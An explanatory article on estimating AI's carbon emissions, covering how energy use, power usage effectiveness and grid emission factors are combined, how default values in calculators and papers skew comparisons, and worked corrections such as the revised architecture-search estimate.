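# Carbon Accounting for AI: Grid Emission Factors, PUE Defaults and the Limits of Comparison

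## How an electricity figure becomes a carbon figure

Carbon accounting for artificial intelligence is the practice of estimating how much greenhouse gas results from training an AI model or from running it for its users. Computers emit almost nothing where they stand. The gas leaves the power plants that feed them, often far away and on a network that many other plants also supply, so nobody can attach an instrument to a model and read off its emissions. Researchers and companies start instead from an amount of electricity and convert it. Most published carbon figures for AI rest on the same short calculation:

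emissions = IT energy × PUE × emission factor

IT energy is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Multiplying it by power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives the electricity used by the whole data centre, and multiplying that by the emission factor gives the greenhouse gas emissions. The last step is standard in corporate carbon accounting. Under the GHG Protocol, the most widely used set of rules for counting a company's greenhouse gases, kilowatt-hours are one kind of "activity data", like litres of fuel or kilometres driven, and the accountant multiplies each by its own factor (Deloitte's *Glossary of Selected Terms* reproduces the definition). For AI, the hard part is finding the numbers to multiply. In *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a review of how researchers measure AI's footprint, Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) warn that the calculation looks like "simple multiplication"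 but the result depends on where the estimator draws the boundary, how they measure and which data they choose.

### The terms and their units

IT energy is the electricity used by servers, storage and network equipment. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a chip that draws 700 watts for ten hours uses 7 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh). *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) metered Google's Gemini assistant in service and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, of which cooling and other overheads took 0.02. The AI chips used 0.14 of the remaining 0.22 watt-hours, and the rest went to the host machines' processors and memory and to idle machines held in reserve. An estimate based on the chips alone would have missed more than a third of the IT energy.

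A data centre also needs power for cooling, and it loses some in converting electricity to the form that servers use. PUE is facility energy, which includes these overheads, divided by IT energy, the energy that reaches the computers. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, introduced the ratio in 2007. The international standard ISO (2016) later fixed the formula and specified that both energies must come from the same period. ISO (2026) replaced that edition and added a requirement for cases where an operator cannot measure one of the two as specified. PUE has no units, and it cannot fall below 1.0 because facility energy includes IT energy. At a PUE of 1.09, the facility uses another 0.09 kWh on overheads for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

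The emission factor, often called carbon intensity, is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, usually given in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, counts methane, nitrous oxide and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The simplest factor is an average, which divides a grid's total emissions over a period by its total generation. For the United States in 2023, the Energy Information Administration reports 1.53 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 4.18 trillion kilowatt-hours in *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?*, or about 366 grams per kilowatt-hour. Coal plants emitted about 1,050 grams per kilowatt-hour and gas plants about 435, while the agency counts wind, solar, hydropower and biomass as carbon neutral. The average therefore changes with the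 mix of plants on the grid, both from hour to hour and from year to year.

An emission factor has the same numerical value in grams per kilowatt-hour as in kilograms per megawatt-hour, which makes the conversion easy to do by hand. However, American statistics often use pounds per megawatt-hour, and reading pounds as kilograms inflates the result by a factor of 2.2.

The scope an emission falls under depends on which company is reporting it. The GHG Protocol divides a company's emissions into Scope 1, from its own facilities and vehicles; Scope 2, from generating the energy it buys; and Scope 3, from everything else in its value chain. When a company runs its own model on power bought from the grid, the formula gives a Scope 2 figure. For a business that pays to use that model, the same tonnes fall under Scope 3 as part of a purchased service, so adding the two companies' figures together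 would count them twice. A gas turbine that the operator owns on the data-centre site is a Scope 1 source, and a grid average does not apply to it.

The formula leaves out the emissions from making the chips, servers and buildings. Accountants estimate these "embodied" emissions separately and add them to the result.

### The same computing at two PUE values

Take an invented workload that uses 1,000 MWh of IT energy, and suppose that it runs on electricity with an emission factor of 370 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is the American average for 2023, rounded. (That average counts carbon dioxide alone, so the results are strictly tonnes of CO2.)

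Suppose first that the data centre has a PUE of 1.09, the average that Elsworth and colleagues report for Google's fleet. Facility energy is then 1,000 × 1.09 = 1,090 MWh, which gives about 403 tonnes at 370 kilograms per megawatt-hour.

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives an industry average PUE of 1.52, based on annual figures reported by data-centre operators. At that PUE, facility energy becomes 1,520 MWh and emissions about 562 tonnes.

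The work and the chips are the same in both cases. The second figure is 159 tonnes (39%) higher, and all of the increase comes from cooling and power losses. If the workload ran in two such buildings, the 159 tonnes would be a real difference in emissions. If it ran in one building and two analysts guessed different PUEs, at least one of them has the wrong total.

### How errors combine

Because the terms multiply, their errors do too. A 39% error in the PUE produces a 39% error in the result, whether the estimate covers a single prompt or a year of operation. Errors in the same direction compound. If an analyst sets all three terms 20% too high, the estimate is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times the true value, or 73% too high. If all three are 20% too low, the estimate is about half the true value.

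Errors in opposite directions can cancel, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose the workload above has a true PUE of 1.09 and a true emission factor of 370 grams, but an analyst assumes 1.52 and 265 grams. The estimate is 403 tonnes, which is correct even though both inputs are badly off. Anyone who reuses one of those inputs for another site carries over its error without the other error that offset it. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that its inputs are right.

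Some terms in the calculation can be further off than others. PUE cannot be lower than 1.0, and an analyst who uses the industry average for one of the most efficient sites overestimates by about the 39% given above. Grid factors vary more than fivefold between regions within the United States, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a proposed accounting method led by the carbon-accounting company Watershed. IT energy may have the largest error. Bistline and colleagues cite research by Oviedo and others on openly downloadable models, which found that laboratory benchmarks overstate the energy of answering users' requests by 4 to 20 times, mainly because commercial services handle many requests at once, while benchmarks often handle them one at a time. Choosing the PUE carefully therefore matters much more when the energy figure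 is measured than when it is ten times too high.

### Who can see which number

The obvious remedy would be to look the real values up, but they sit with different parties.

Whoever runs the chips can measure much of the IT energy. Modern processors have power sensors that standard software can read, so a researcher renting a cloud server can usually log what its AI chips draw during a run. The researcher cannot see what the building's cooling plant draws. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026), by researchers working on climate models, classes PUE and grid carbon intensity as external factors, which depend on the facility and its location and cannot be determined from a run.

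Donnellan and colleagues describe the data needed to calculate a data centre's PUE as "almost universally available to operators", and 79% of the organisations that answered their question on sustainability metrics collect PUE. But an operator that collects PUE does not necessarily publish it for the site where a given model ran.

Grid operators know which plants are generating at any moment, and public agencies publish average emission factors for grids. But choosing the right average requires knowing which grid supplies the data center, and the provider may not disclose the location. The data center's operator may also have signed contracts for clean power or built its own generators, and a grid average reflects neither.

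A company that owns the data centres, runs the model and buys the electricity can in principle supply every figure the calculation needs. Google came close to doing so when Elsworth and colleagues measured power at the machines' power supplies, hour by hour, and multiplied it by the PUE of each campus. But for the emission factor they used one average across all of Google's data centres for the previous calendar year, after credit for clean-energy purchases. Their carbon figure per prompt therefore does not reflect the grid that supplied any given prompt.

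The usage data customers get depends on how they reach the model, according to Bistline and colleagues. A business that calls a model directly through the developer's programming interface gets counts of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, but little information about where the work happened. A business that goes through a large cloud platform also learns the region. When employees use a chat assistant, the business often gets only a count of credits or interactions. None of these records measures electricity, so the customer also has to estimate the IT energy from tokens and someone else's measurements. Knowing the region doesn't identify the data centre either, because a provider may run one model in several data centres and route each request according to the user's location and the spare capacity.

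### Defaults, and what they do to a comparison

When a site's own figures are unavailable, estimators use default values, typically an industry average for PUE and a national or regional grid average for the emission factor. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the training emissions of a large collection of models, assumes the same PUE for all of them because the data centres' own figures are missing.

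There is a fair case for this approach. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) defends national and regional grid factors as standard practice, in line with the GHG Protocol's advice for cases where the provider has given no specific information. A company with no usage data at all can use a cruder method, multiplying its spending by an average emission figure for the data-processing industry. For a hypothetical firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, Bistline and colleagues get 13.4 tonnes with this method and 5.4 tonnes using token counts, an average PUE and a regional grid factor. The token-based estimate contains several defaults, but it varies with how much computing the firm used rather than with prices.

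The trouble begins when someone sets two such figures side by side. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, reprint a table of training footprints for well-known language models, with the caution that the underlying studies share no standard method. In it, training Gopher, a model from DeepMind, emitted 380 tonnes, and training BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration, emitted 30. That is a gap of nearly thirteen times. The table also gives the terms behind each total, so it is possible to take the gap apart:

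| | Gopher | BLOOM | Gopher ÷ BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,066 MWh | 433 MWh | 2.5 |
| PUE | 1.08 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Emission factor | 330 g/kWh | 57 g/kWh | 5.8 |
| Emissions | 380 t | 30 t | 12.8 |

Most of the difference comes from the grid. Had BLOOM trained on electricity with Gopher's emission factor, its total would have been about 171 tonnes, and Gopher's would have been a little over twice as large. The thirteenfold gap in emissions is real, since where a model is trained affects how much carbon is emitted, but it is a poor measure of how the two models compare as computing workloads. A reader with only the totals could not tell how much of the gap comes from the grid.

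Defaults make comparison harder still, because the factor behind a gap between two carbon figures may not describe any actual site. Two estimates that use the same default PUE and grid factor differ only in their energy figures, which helps in comparing models but not the places they run. If the estimators chose different defaults, the same workload can come out at 403 tonnes in one publication and 562 in another, a difference that reflects the assumptions rather than the AI systems.

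## The values that calculators and papers assume when data are missing

Papers often put their default values in a footnote or an appendix, and some leave them out. A reader can usually recover them by dividing one published number by another. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimates the energy and emissions from training a Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. It lists an average power of 1,515 watts, a run of 84 hours, 201 kWh of energy and 192 pounds of CO2e. Power times hours comes to only 127 kWh, so the 201 must include a PUE of 1.58. Dividing 192 pounds by 201 kWh gives an emission factor of about 433 grams per kilowatt-hour. The PUE is the global average from the Uptime Institute's 2018 survey of data centres, and the emission factor is the American grid average from the US Environmental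 Protection Agency (EPA).

The same division shows whether an energy figure already includes the building's overheads. The table that Rottenberg and colleagues reprint lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 1,287 MWh, with a PUE of 1.1, an emission factor of 429 grams per kWh and a total of 552 tonnes. Multiplying the energy by the emission factor already gives 552 tonnes, so the 1,287 MWh must be facility energy, which includes overheads. Gopher's 1,066 MWh gives its published total only when it is also multiplied by the PUE, so it is IT energy. The energy column therefore mixes the two, and multiplying GPT-3's figure by its PUE a second time gives 607 tonnes.

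The often-quoted figure of 552 tonnes for GPT-3 comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. OpenAI gave them the chips' power draw and the PUE, but for the grid's emission factor they used a default, the American average for 2020.

The value of an unexplained PUE often indicates which year's survey it came from. *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) gives the survey averages as 1.58 for 2018, 1.67 for 2019 and 1.59 for 2020, so an unexplained 1.67 very probably came from the 2019 survey. The regions that papers assign to these averages are less reliable than the numbers. Strubell and colleagues call 1.58 a global average, while Patterson and colleagues call it the American average. *Citation Parsing and Analysis with Language Models* (2025) calls 1.56 the 2024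 average for data centres in the United States, although it is the industry-wide average from that year's Uptime survey.

That last paper is a typical example of how researchers use defaults. It estimates the emissions from running one Nvidia H200 chip for six hours by multiplying that time by the chip's maximum rated power of 700 watts, a PUE of 1.56 and a US grid average of 373 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives 2.46 kg. Every value except the six hours is an assumption, but the paper shows each step, so a reader with better values can easily redo the calculation.

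### Defaults in tools and papers

Many researchers use a calculator to estimate emissions. ML CO2 Impact is a web form where users enter the hardware, the hours and the cloud region. Green Algorithms is a similar form for any kind of scientific computing. CodeCarbon is a software library that logs power draw while a program runs, and EcoLogits is one that estimates the impact of each request an application sends to a commercial model. Kim and colleagues compared these and about ten other tools in late 2025, and the table below gives the PUE values they recorded for these four. Developers change defaults between releases, so a reader checking an old estimate needs the version its author ran, and anyone using a tool today should check its current settings.

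Cloud customers can also use Cloud Carbon Footprint, an open tool that works from cloud usage records. For Microsoft's Azure cloud, it uses a fixed PUE of 1.185, a worldwide value from Microsoft, and keeps each region's grid factor constant over time, according to *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025). The newest entry in the table is a method for companies that buy AI by the token, from *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026).

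| Tool or paper | Default PUE | Default emission factor (g/kWh) | Year and source | Can a user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML CO2 Impact | none applied | no single value | the cloud region's own factor | factor only |
| Green Algorithms | 1.67 | 475 | world average, 2018 | yes |
| CodeCarbon | none outside known cloud sites | 475 if the region is unknown | world average, undated | yes |
| EcoLogits | 1.2 | world mix | database of ADEME, the French environment agency | yes |
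| Cloud Carbon Footprint (Azure) | 1.185 | by region | Microsoft; the EPA and the tool's developers | region only |
| Strubell and colleagues | 1.58 | 433 | Uptime, 2018; EPA, 2018 | a reader can recompute |
| Patterson and colleagues, average site | 1.59 | 429 | American averages, 2020 | a reader can recompute |
| *Citation Parsing and Analysis with Language Models* | 1.56 | 373 | Uptime, 2024; EPA | a reader can recompute |
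| *Hugging Carbon* | 1.2 | 445 | PUE assumed; world average, International Energy Agency | region, where known |
| Llopis-Garcia | 1.20 | 483.2 | PUE an author choice; world average for 2023, Ember | region |

The tools that Kim and colleagues reviewed have default PUEs from 1.0 to 1.67, so two people who accept the defaults can get results 67% apart for the same run. One tool defaults to 1.05, the PUE of a particular German supercomputer, which is appropriate for few users of other machines. The factor of 475 grams appears three times in the review, once as the average for 2018, once as the average for 2019 and once with no year. Developers seem to have copied it from one another. A few recent papers, including *Measured from the feed* (2026), draw both the PUE and the emission factor from distributions instead of using single values.

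In April 2021, Patterson and colleagues ran two calculators on training runs whose energy use they had measured or obtained. ML CO2 Impact returned between 0.53 and 1.64 times their own emissions figures, with a geometric average of 0.92. Green Algorithms returned between 0.91 and 2.42 times their figures, averaging 1.48. They did not separate the causes, so the gap may come from the PUE, the grid or the assumed chip power. For Meena, a Google chatbot, the Green Algorithms paper listed 164 tonnes, the live calculator gave 85, and their own figure was 96.

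### One PUE for thousands of models

*Hugging Carbon* estimates emissions for 5,227 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, so almost everything in it depends on how it fills gaps in the data. For the emission factor, it uses the training region or factor that the developers disclosed. If they disclosed neither, it infers the region from the organisation's computing infrastructure or institutional affiliation. If that fails too, it uses the world average of 0.445 tonnes per MWh.

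The first rule seldom applies, because only 54 of the 5,227 models come with a training region and only five with a grid factor. The paper's totals by country, about 23,000 tonnes for the United States and 20,000 for China, therefore largely reflect where the developers are based. A university group that rented servers abroad may well be assigned its home country's factor.

When PUE is missing, the paper assumes a value of 1.2. It gives the usual range as 1.2 to 1.7, so the default is at the bottom, and a site at 1.7 would emit 42% more than the method estimates. The paper compares its estimates with the emissions that developers published for 292 models. After the extremes were trimmed, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figures. This suggests that the estimates are usually the right order of magnitude, but it is a weak test of the defaults because many published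 figures also come from calculators. For example, the emissions field on Hugging Face relies on CodeCarbon.

The closest match in the comparison, an estimate of 25 tonnes for BLOOM against a disclosed 24.7, may be partly a coincidence. The table from Rottenberg and colleagues lists BLOOM at 25 tonnes before PUE and 30 tonnes after it. If the paper's estimate includes the PUE of 1.2, as the method prescribes, it covers overhead electricity that the disclosed figure leaves out.

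### From a bill to a carbon figure

Llopis-Garcia starts from what a customer has, a bill with a model name, some token counts and perhaps a region. Take a short chat exchange of 928 input tokens and 282 output tokens on a mid-sized model. (Those are the method's defaults for a customer who knows only how many messages its staff sent.)

The method first weights the tokens, because a model uses less energy reading a token than writing one. An input token counts as 0.30 of an output token, and an input token cached from an earlier request counts as 0.05. The energy benchmark behind the method divides all of a request's energy by its output tokens, so its per-token figure already includes some energy for reading. To avoid counting that energy twice, the method divides the weighted sum by 1.339. The chat comes to (282 + 0.30 × 928) ÷ 1.339, or about 419 "effective" tokens. The 0.30 comes from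 a small experiment on one model, and nobody has published an energy measurement to support the 0.05.

The next step converts the model name into an energy figure. The dataset has measured values for 18 open-weight variants, and customers use those values for these models. Every closed commercial model is assigned to one of three classes. If the developer has disclosed the model's size, the class depends on size. A model that uses all its parts for every token is small up to 15 billion parameters, mid-sized up to 70 billion and frontier above that. The thresholds are higher for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parts at a time. If the size is secret, the class depends on the price tier. Names containing "mini", "flash" or "haiku" go in the small class, "sonnet" or "pro" in the mid-sized class and "opus" or "ultra" in the frontier class. Names are matched against a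 file of 187 patterns, and the longest match is used. A name that fits no pattern goes in the class with the highest energy use, and the preparer has to flag it.

The price tier is only a rough proxy for model size. Three models that developers sold in 2026 as efficient versions turned out to belong in the frontier class once their sizes were public.

The measured energy for the middle class averages 0.4285 joules per output token, or 0.119 kWh per million tokens, counting only the AI chips. Llopis-Garcia multiplies this by 1.50 for the rest of the server and by 1.10 for machines that stand idle in reserve, which gives 0.196 kWh of IT energy. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.20 gives 0.236 kWh of facility energy. Llopis-Garcia calls the 1.20 "an author choice, not a sourced one" and gives a range of 1.09 to 1.45, which changes the electricity term by −9% to +21%.

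If the customer has fixed the region, the method then uses the grid emission factor for that country, US sub-grid or cloud region. It uses the EU average if a contract limits data processing to the European Union, but a marketing statement about where data are stored is not enough. If the region is unknown, or the provider routes requests worldwide, it uses the world average of 0.4832 kg per kWh.

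At that factor, processing a million effective tokens on a mid-sized model emits 0.114 kg through electricity use. Manufacturing the servers and constructing the building add about 0.005 kg, for a total of 0.119 kg. Training adds 0.003 kg per million unweighted billed tokens. The chat exchange emits about 0.05 grams.

On a server in Stockholm the same exchange would come to about 0.01 grams. The world average is higher than all but two of the other sixteen regional factors in the paper's main table, so a customer who does not know the region will usually overstate emissions. For Amazon's large Virginia region, the electricity and hardware part comes out 55% too high. The fallback for unknown model names also tends to overstate emissions. A small model in Stockholm, entered under an unrecognised name and with no region, gets a factor more than a hundred times its proper one. Erring upwards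 is defensible because it gives customers a reason to find out the region, but other methods use different defaults. Bistline and colleagues, for instance, use the American average, which Ember puts at 393 grams, so the electricity part of the same bill comes out about a fifth lower.

Llopis-Garcia acknowledges that none of these estimates has been checked against metered energy use. The method puts the chat exchange at 0.10 watt-hours of facility energy. The median Gemini prompt that Elsworth and colleagues measured used 0.24 watt-hours, although Google does not say how many tokens it had. Most other published estimates that could describe a mid-sized model exceed the method's figures by an even larger factor. One likely reason the method's figures are lower is that the benchmark values come from the most efficient settings that still produce text at a comfortable reading speed. Averaging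 over all the acceptable settings would raise the mid-class energy by a factor of 2.9.

### The architecture search that shrank 88-fold

Energy errors of that size have a well-known precedent. In 2019, researchers at Google found an improved Transformer using "architecture search", in which a program tries thousands of network designs and keeps the best. They reported 979 million training steps on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Strubell and colleagues estimated the search's emissions at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about five times their figure for a car over its lifetime, including fuel.

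Strubell and colleagues calculated the 284-tonne figure for the architecture search as if it had run on Nvidia P100 chips. They assumed that every step trained the large version of the Transformer on eight chips, then applied a PUE of 1.58 and the American grid average. They also list the search's TPU time, roughly 32,600 hours, but leave the carbon column for that row blank because no public source gave a TPU's power draw.

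Two years later Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone behind the original search, rechecked the estimate. Google had an obvious interest in a lower number, but they published their arithmetic. The search had used a small stand-in task, in which each step trained the smaller version of the Transformer, which needed 2.3 times less computation, on batches one-eighth the size. Correcting for that alone, while keeping the P100 chips and both averages, lowers the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2.

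The remaining corrections replace average values with those for the actual site. The search ran in a Google data centre in Georgia with a PUE of 1.10, on TPUs that needed 3.3 times less energy for the same work.

| Correction | Divides the estimate by | Tonnes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | | 284 |
| Small stand-in task in place of the full-size one | 18.7 | 15.2 |
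| TPUs in place of P100 chips | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10 in place of 1.58 | 1.44 | 3.2 |
| Georgia's grid in place of the American average | 1.00 | 3.2 |

The data-centre and grid defaults account for a factor of 1.44 in the factor-of-88 correction that Patterson and colleagues published, which people sometimes cite as a warning against average values. Georgia's grid was at 431 grams per kilowatt-hour in the month of the search, against a national average of 433, so the grid default happened to be almost exactly right. (Patterson and colleagues print the national average as 423, but only 433 gives the 15.2 tonnes.) If Strubell and colleagues had had a power figure for the TPU, they could have multiplied it by the hours in their own table, kept both defaults and arrived at 4.6 tonnes, which is 44% too high.

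In their defence, Strubell and colleagues were estimating the emissions of the search for an ordinary laboratory with ordinary chips, so an average PUE makes sense. On that reading, the right comparison is with 15.2 tonnes, or perhaps somewhat more, since they put a P100's share of server power at 189 watts and Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts on a similar job. Patterson and colleagues also accept some of the blame, because the Google paper scattered its description of the search over several sections.

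Newspapers then made a separate error by reporting the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one model. The figure is for a search, which happens once for a whole family of problems and produces a result that many later models use. The same table gives 192 pounds for a single training run of the large Transformer. The paper made this mistake easier to make by listing the search under "Training one model" in the summary at the front.

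### The 1,000 MWh example under three sets of defaults

For the 1,000 MWh workload from the previous section, only the PUE and the emission factor remain to fill in.

| Defaults from | PUE | Emission factor | Facility energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hugging Carbon* | 1.2 | 445 g/kWh | 1,200 MWh | 534 t |
| Llopis-Garcia | 1.20 | 483.2 g/kWh | 1,200 MWh | 580 t |
| Green Algorithms | 1.67 | 475 g/kWh | 1,670 MWh | 793 t |

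All three emission factors are world averages and lie within 9% of one another, but the highest total is 49% above the lowest. This is mainly because one PUE comes from a 2019 survey and the other two are guesses for a modern site. The first two rows differ by 46 tonnes only because they use different world averages.

*Citation Parsing and Analysis with Language Models* uses a default PUE of 1.56 and a default emission factor of 373 grams, which give 582 tonnes. This is almost the same as Llopis-Garcia's 580 because the PUE is 30% higher and the emission factor is 23% lower. The 373-gram factor is for the United States rather than the world and counts only carbon dioxide.

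## Choosing a PUE value, and checking what it multiplies

All three totals in the last table hold only if the 1,000 MWh is IT energy. Published energy figures for AI often cover something else. Some count only the AI chips, and others already include the whole facility. PUE converts IT energy into facility energy and gives a wrong answer for anything else, so an estimator has to find out what the figure measures before choosing a value.

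### From the chip to the server

An AI chip shares its server with ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and fans, all of which count as IT equipment. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The meter was in the rack's power strip, so it measured the power used by everything inside the case. The server drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model with 13 billion parameters. It reached 8.43 kW in a stress test that loaded the AI chips and ordinary processors together, and drew 1.86 kW with no job running.

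Llopis-Garcia turns these readings into a multiplier. The node's eight chips are rated at 700 watts each, or 5.6 kW in total. During the training run they drew 93% of that, about 5.2 kW, and the whole node drew 1.52 times as much. The combined stress test gives 1.51, and a test that loaded only the AI chips gives 1.42. Another analysis of the same training run gives 1.41, but it divides by the full 5.6 kW, which understates the power drawn by the rest of the server. Llopis-Garcia settles on 1.50.

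That ratio is better supported for this node than for AI servers in general. Google's measurements of Gemini imply 1.43, its TPU machines average 1.88 over five generations, and one benchmark of other servers suggests 1.2 to 1.3. The ratio also depends on how hard the chips work. Chips answering users' requests often draw well under their rated power, but the power used by memory and fans does not fall in proportion, so the ratio rises. A power reading for the whole server is better than an estimate from the chips and does not need to be multiplied by this ratio.

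Estimators without a meter often use the manufacturer's power ratings, which can be too high or too low. The Brookhaven node is rated at 10.2 kW, and multiplying that figure by the node's running hours overstates the training run's energy use by about 29%. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, combined the Brookhaven readings with public benchmark data from another operator's H100 servers. The most demanding of their nine training jobs averaged 76% of rated power. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37%, while their model, which predicts a node's power from the amount of arithmetic it does, was off by about 11%.

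Using only the chips' rated power, by contrast, underestimates the node's draw. Eight chips at 700 watts come to 5.6 kW, 29% below the 7.92 kW that the node drew. According to Newkirk and colleagues, Meta estimates the training footprint of its Llama models from rated chip power and chip-hours, which leaves out the power used by the rest of the node. The six-hour estimate in *Citation Parsing and Analysis with Language Models* leaves it out too.

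IT energy also includes network switches and storage outside the server. *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's border and security databases, puts servers at around 60% of all electricity used in data centres in general, storage at around 5% and networking at up to 5%. With those shares, measuring only at the servers could miss IT energy equal to up to a sixth of what the servers use. The shares may be quite different in an AI cluster, but storage and networking still use some energy.

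### Machines waiting for work

A company that serves a model to the public keeps spare machines running to handle surges in requests or server failures. Those machines also use electricity, so a measurement taken on a busy server has to be scaled up to include them. Llopis-Garcia multiplies by 1.10, based on Google's finding that idle machines added 0.02 watt-hours to the 0.20 used by the active ones for a median Gemini prompt.

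The multiplier follows from how busy the fleet is:

idle multiplier = 1 + p × (1 − U) ÷ U

Here U is the share of machine time spent working, and p is the power of an idle machine as a fraction of its working power. For a fleet that is busy 75% of the time, with p at 0.30, the result is 1 + 0.30 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 1.10. At 60%, it is 1.20. No provider discloses p, so the 0.30 is an assumption. The Brookhaven node gives it some support, since that node drew 23% as much power idle as in training, and a machine that holds a model in memory probably draws more than one with nothing loaded.

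The 1.10 is more likely to be low than high, because Google counted only the idle machines assigned to the same model and left out spare capacity elsewhere in its fleet. Oviedo and others separately modeled daily swings in demand and backup capacity, and got about 1.19.

Training needs no allowance for idle time because operators schedule it to keep the machines full. Capacity rented by the hour needs none either, because the contracted hours already include the idle ones.

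### Where the meter sat

Taken together, these steps make the right multiplication depend on the location of the meter:

| Where the reading comes from | What it covers | To reach facility energy, multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors in the AI chips | AI chips only | about 1.5, then 1.10 if the model is serving users, then PUE |
| Server or rack power strip | the whole server | 1.10 if the model is serving users, then PUE |
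| Utility meter for the site | servers, cooling and losses | nothing |

Suppose that sensors in the chips record 1,000 MWh during a training run, while the servers as a whole use about 1,500 MWh. An analyst who applies a PUE of 1.20 to the chip reading gets 1,200 MWh, but the facility uses about 1,800 MWh, so the estimate omits a third of the electricity. This error is easy to make because the software that researchers use to log power often measures little besides the chips.

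The opposite error is to apply a PUE to an energy figure that already includes the building's overhead, such as the 1,287 MWh for GPT-3 in the previous section. This adds 9% at a PUE of 1.09 and 52% at 1.52. Energy figures from company reports and electricity bills usually come from the utility meter, so they do not need a PUE.

### What the standard measures

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026) requires both energy figures in the PUE ratio to cover the same twelve consecutive months. Cooling energy varies with the weather, so a ratio measured only in January understates the annual PUE of most northern sites. The standard calls a ratio measured over any other period an interim PUE.

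Operators may measure IT energy at any of three points, and the PUE of the same building depends on which one they use. Category 1 measures it at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the site running through power cuts. Category 2 measures it at the output of the distribution units that feed the racks, and category 3 at the IT equipment itself. Electricity lost between the UPS and the servers therefore counts as IT energy in category 1 and as overhead in category 3.

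A hypothetical site uses 1,300 MWh a year, of which 1,050 MWh leaves the UPS, 1,030 MWh leaves the distribution units and 1,000 MWh reaches the servers. Its PUE is 1.24 in category 1, 1.26 in category 2 and 1.30 in category 3. An analyst who multiplies the metered server energy by the category 1 PUE gets 1,240 MWh, nearly 5% too little. That error is modest for a carbon estimate but large for a study of the overhead itself. ISO/IEC recommends category 2 or 3 for any PUE of 1.15 or lower.

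A properly reported PUE value includes the category as a subscript and the date on which the twelve months ended. Few values in circulation include both. Uptime, for example, asks survey respondents only for "the average annual PUE", so two respondents may have divided by IT energy measured at different points.

The standard itself includes a default value. Some data centres buy chilled water from a district cooling company, which uses electricity at its own plant to chill it. To count that electricity, the operator multiplies the heat the water carries away by the supplier's conversion factor. In the standard's example, the supplier uses 0.2 kWh of electricity per kWh of heat removed, but an operator who cannot get the supplier's figure has to use 0.4. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so a site cooled entirely this way could report a PUE about 0.2 higher because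 it lacked the supplier's figure.

PUE counts the electricity that on-site generators produce, not the fuel they use, so an inefficient gas turbine does not raise PUE.

### Design, annual, site and fleet values

The PUE in the formula should be the annual figure for the site that did the work, but companies publish several other numbers under the same name. A designed PUE is a projection from engineering targets, made before the building has run for a year. eu-LISA warns that a data centre designed for 1.3 frequently runs at 1.4 in operation. Gaps in the racks let hot and cold air mix, the chillers work harder than the designers assumed, and the building opens partly empty, so power and cooling equipment sized for a full load runs inefficiently. A design value for a new AI site is therefore better used as the low end of a range than as the central estimate.

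A partial PUE covers one zone, such as a single hall, and divides the total energy used inside that boundary by the IT energy used inside it. A low value may only mean that the chillers are outside the boundary.

A fleet PUE is an average across a company's data centres, so it does not show the differences between sites. It is usually the only figure a cloud customer can find.

### What operators report

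Most industry-average PUE values come from Uptime's survey. Its mean fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, as operators fixed the cheapest problems, and has stayed between 1.52 and 1.67 since 2018. The 2026 mean of 1.52 comes from 644 operators who answered the PUE question in an online survey that Donnellan and colleagues ran in April and May. Of the respondents, 23% work in a data centre with a PUE below 1.3, and 27% work in one over 15 years old.

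That mean counts each answer once, so a small server hall has as much weight as a giant campus. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights the average by capacity and gets 1.36, which is lower because big sites are more efficient. For example, in a hypothetical industry with nine 1 MW sites at a PUE of 1.6 and one 20 MW site at 1.2, the plain average is 1.56 and the capacity-weighted average is 1.32. The weighted figure has also fallen faster than the plain one since at least 2024.

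The survey has a third average, of 1.45, for the largest data centre that each respondent's organisation runs. This makes older figures harder to interpret, because Uptime has not always described its main question in the same way. In the 2026 report, the question is about "your data center", whereas Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, say it is about the operator's largest one. Their sample had 519 sites, about 5% of the 10,205 data centres in a commercial directory, and half of those sites had a PUE above 1.5.

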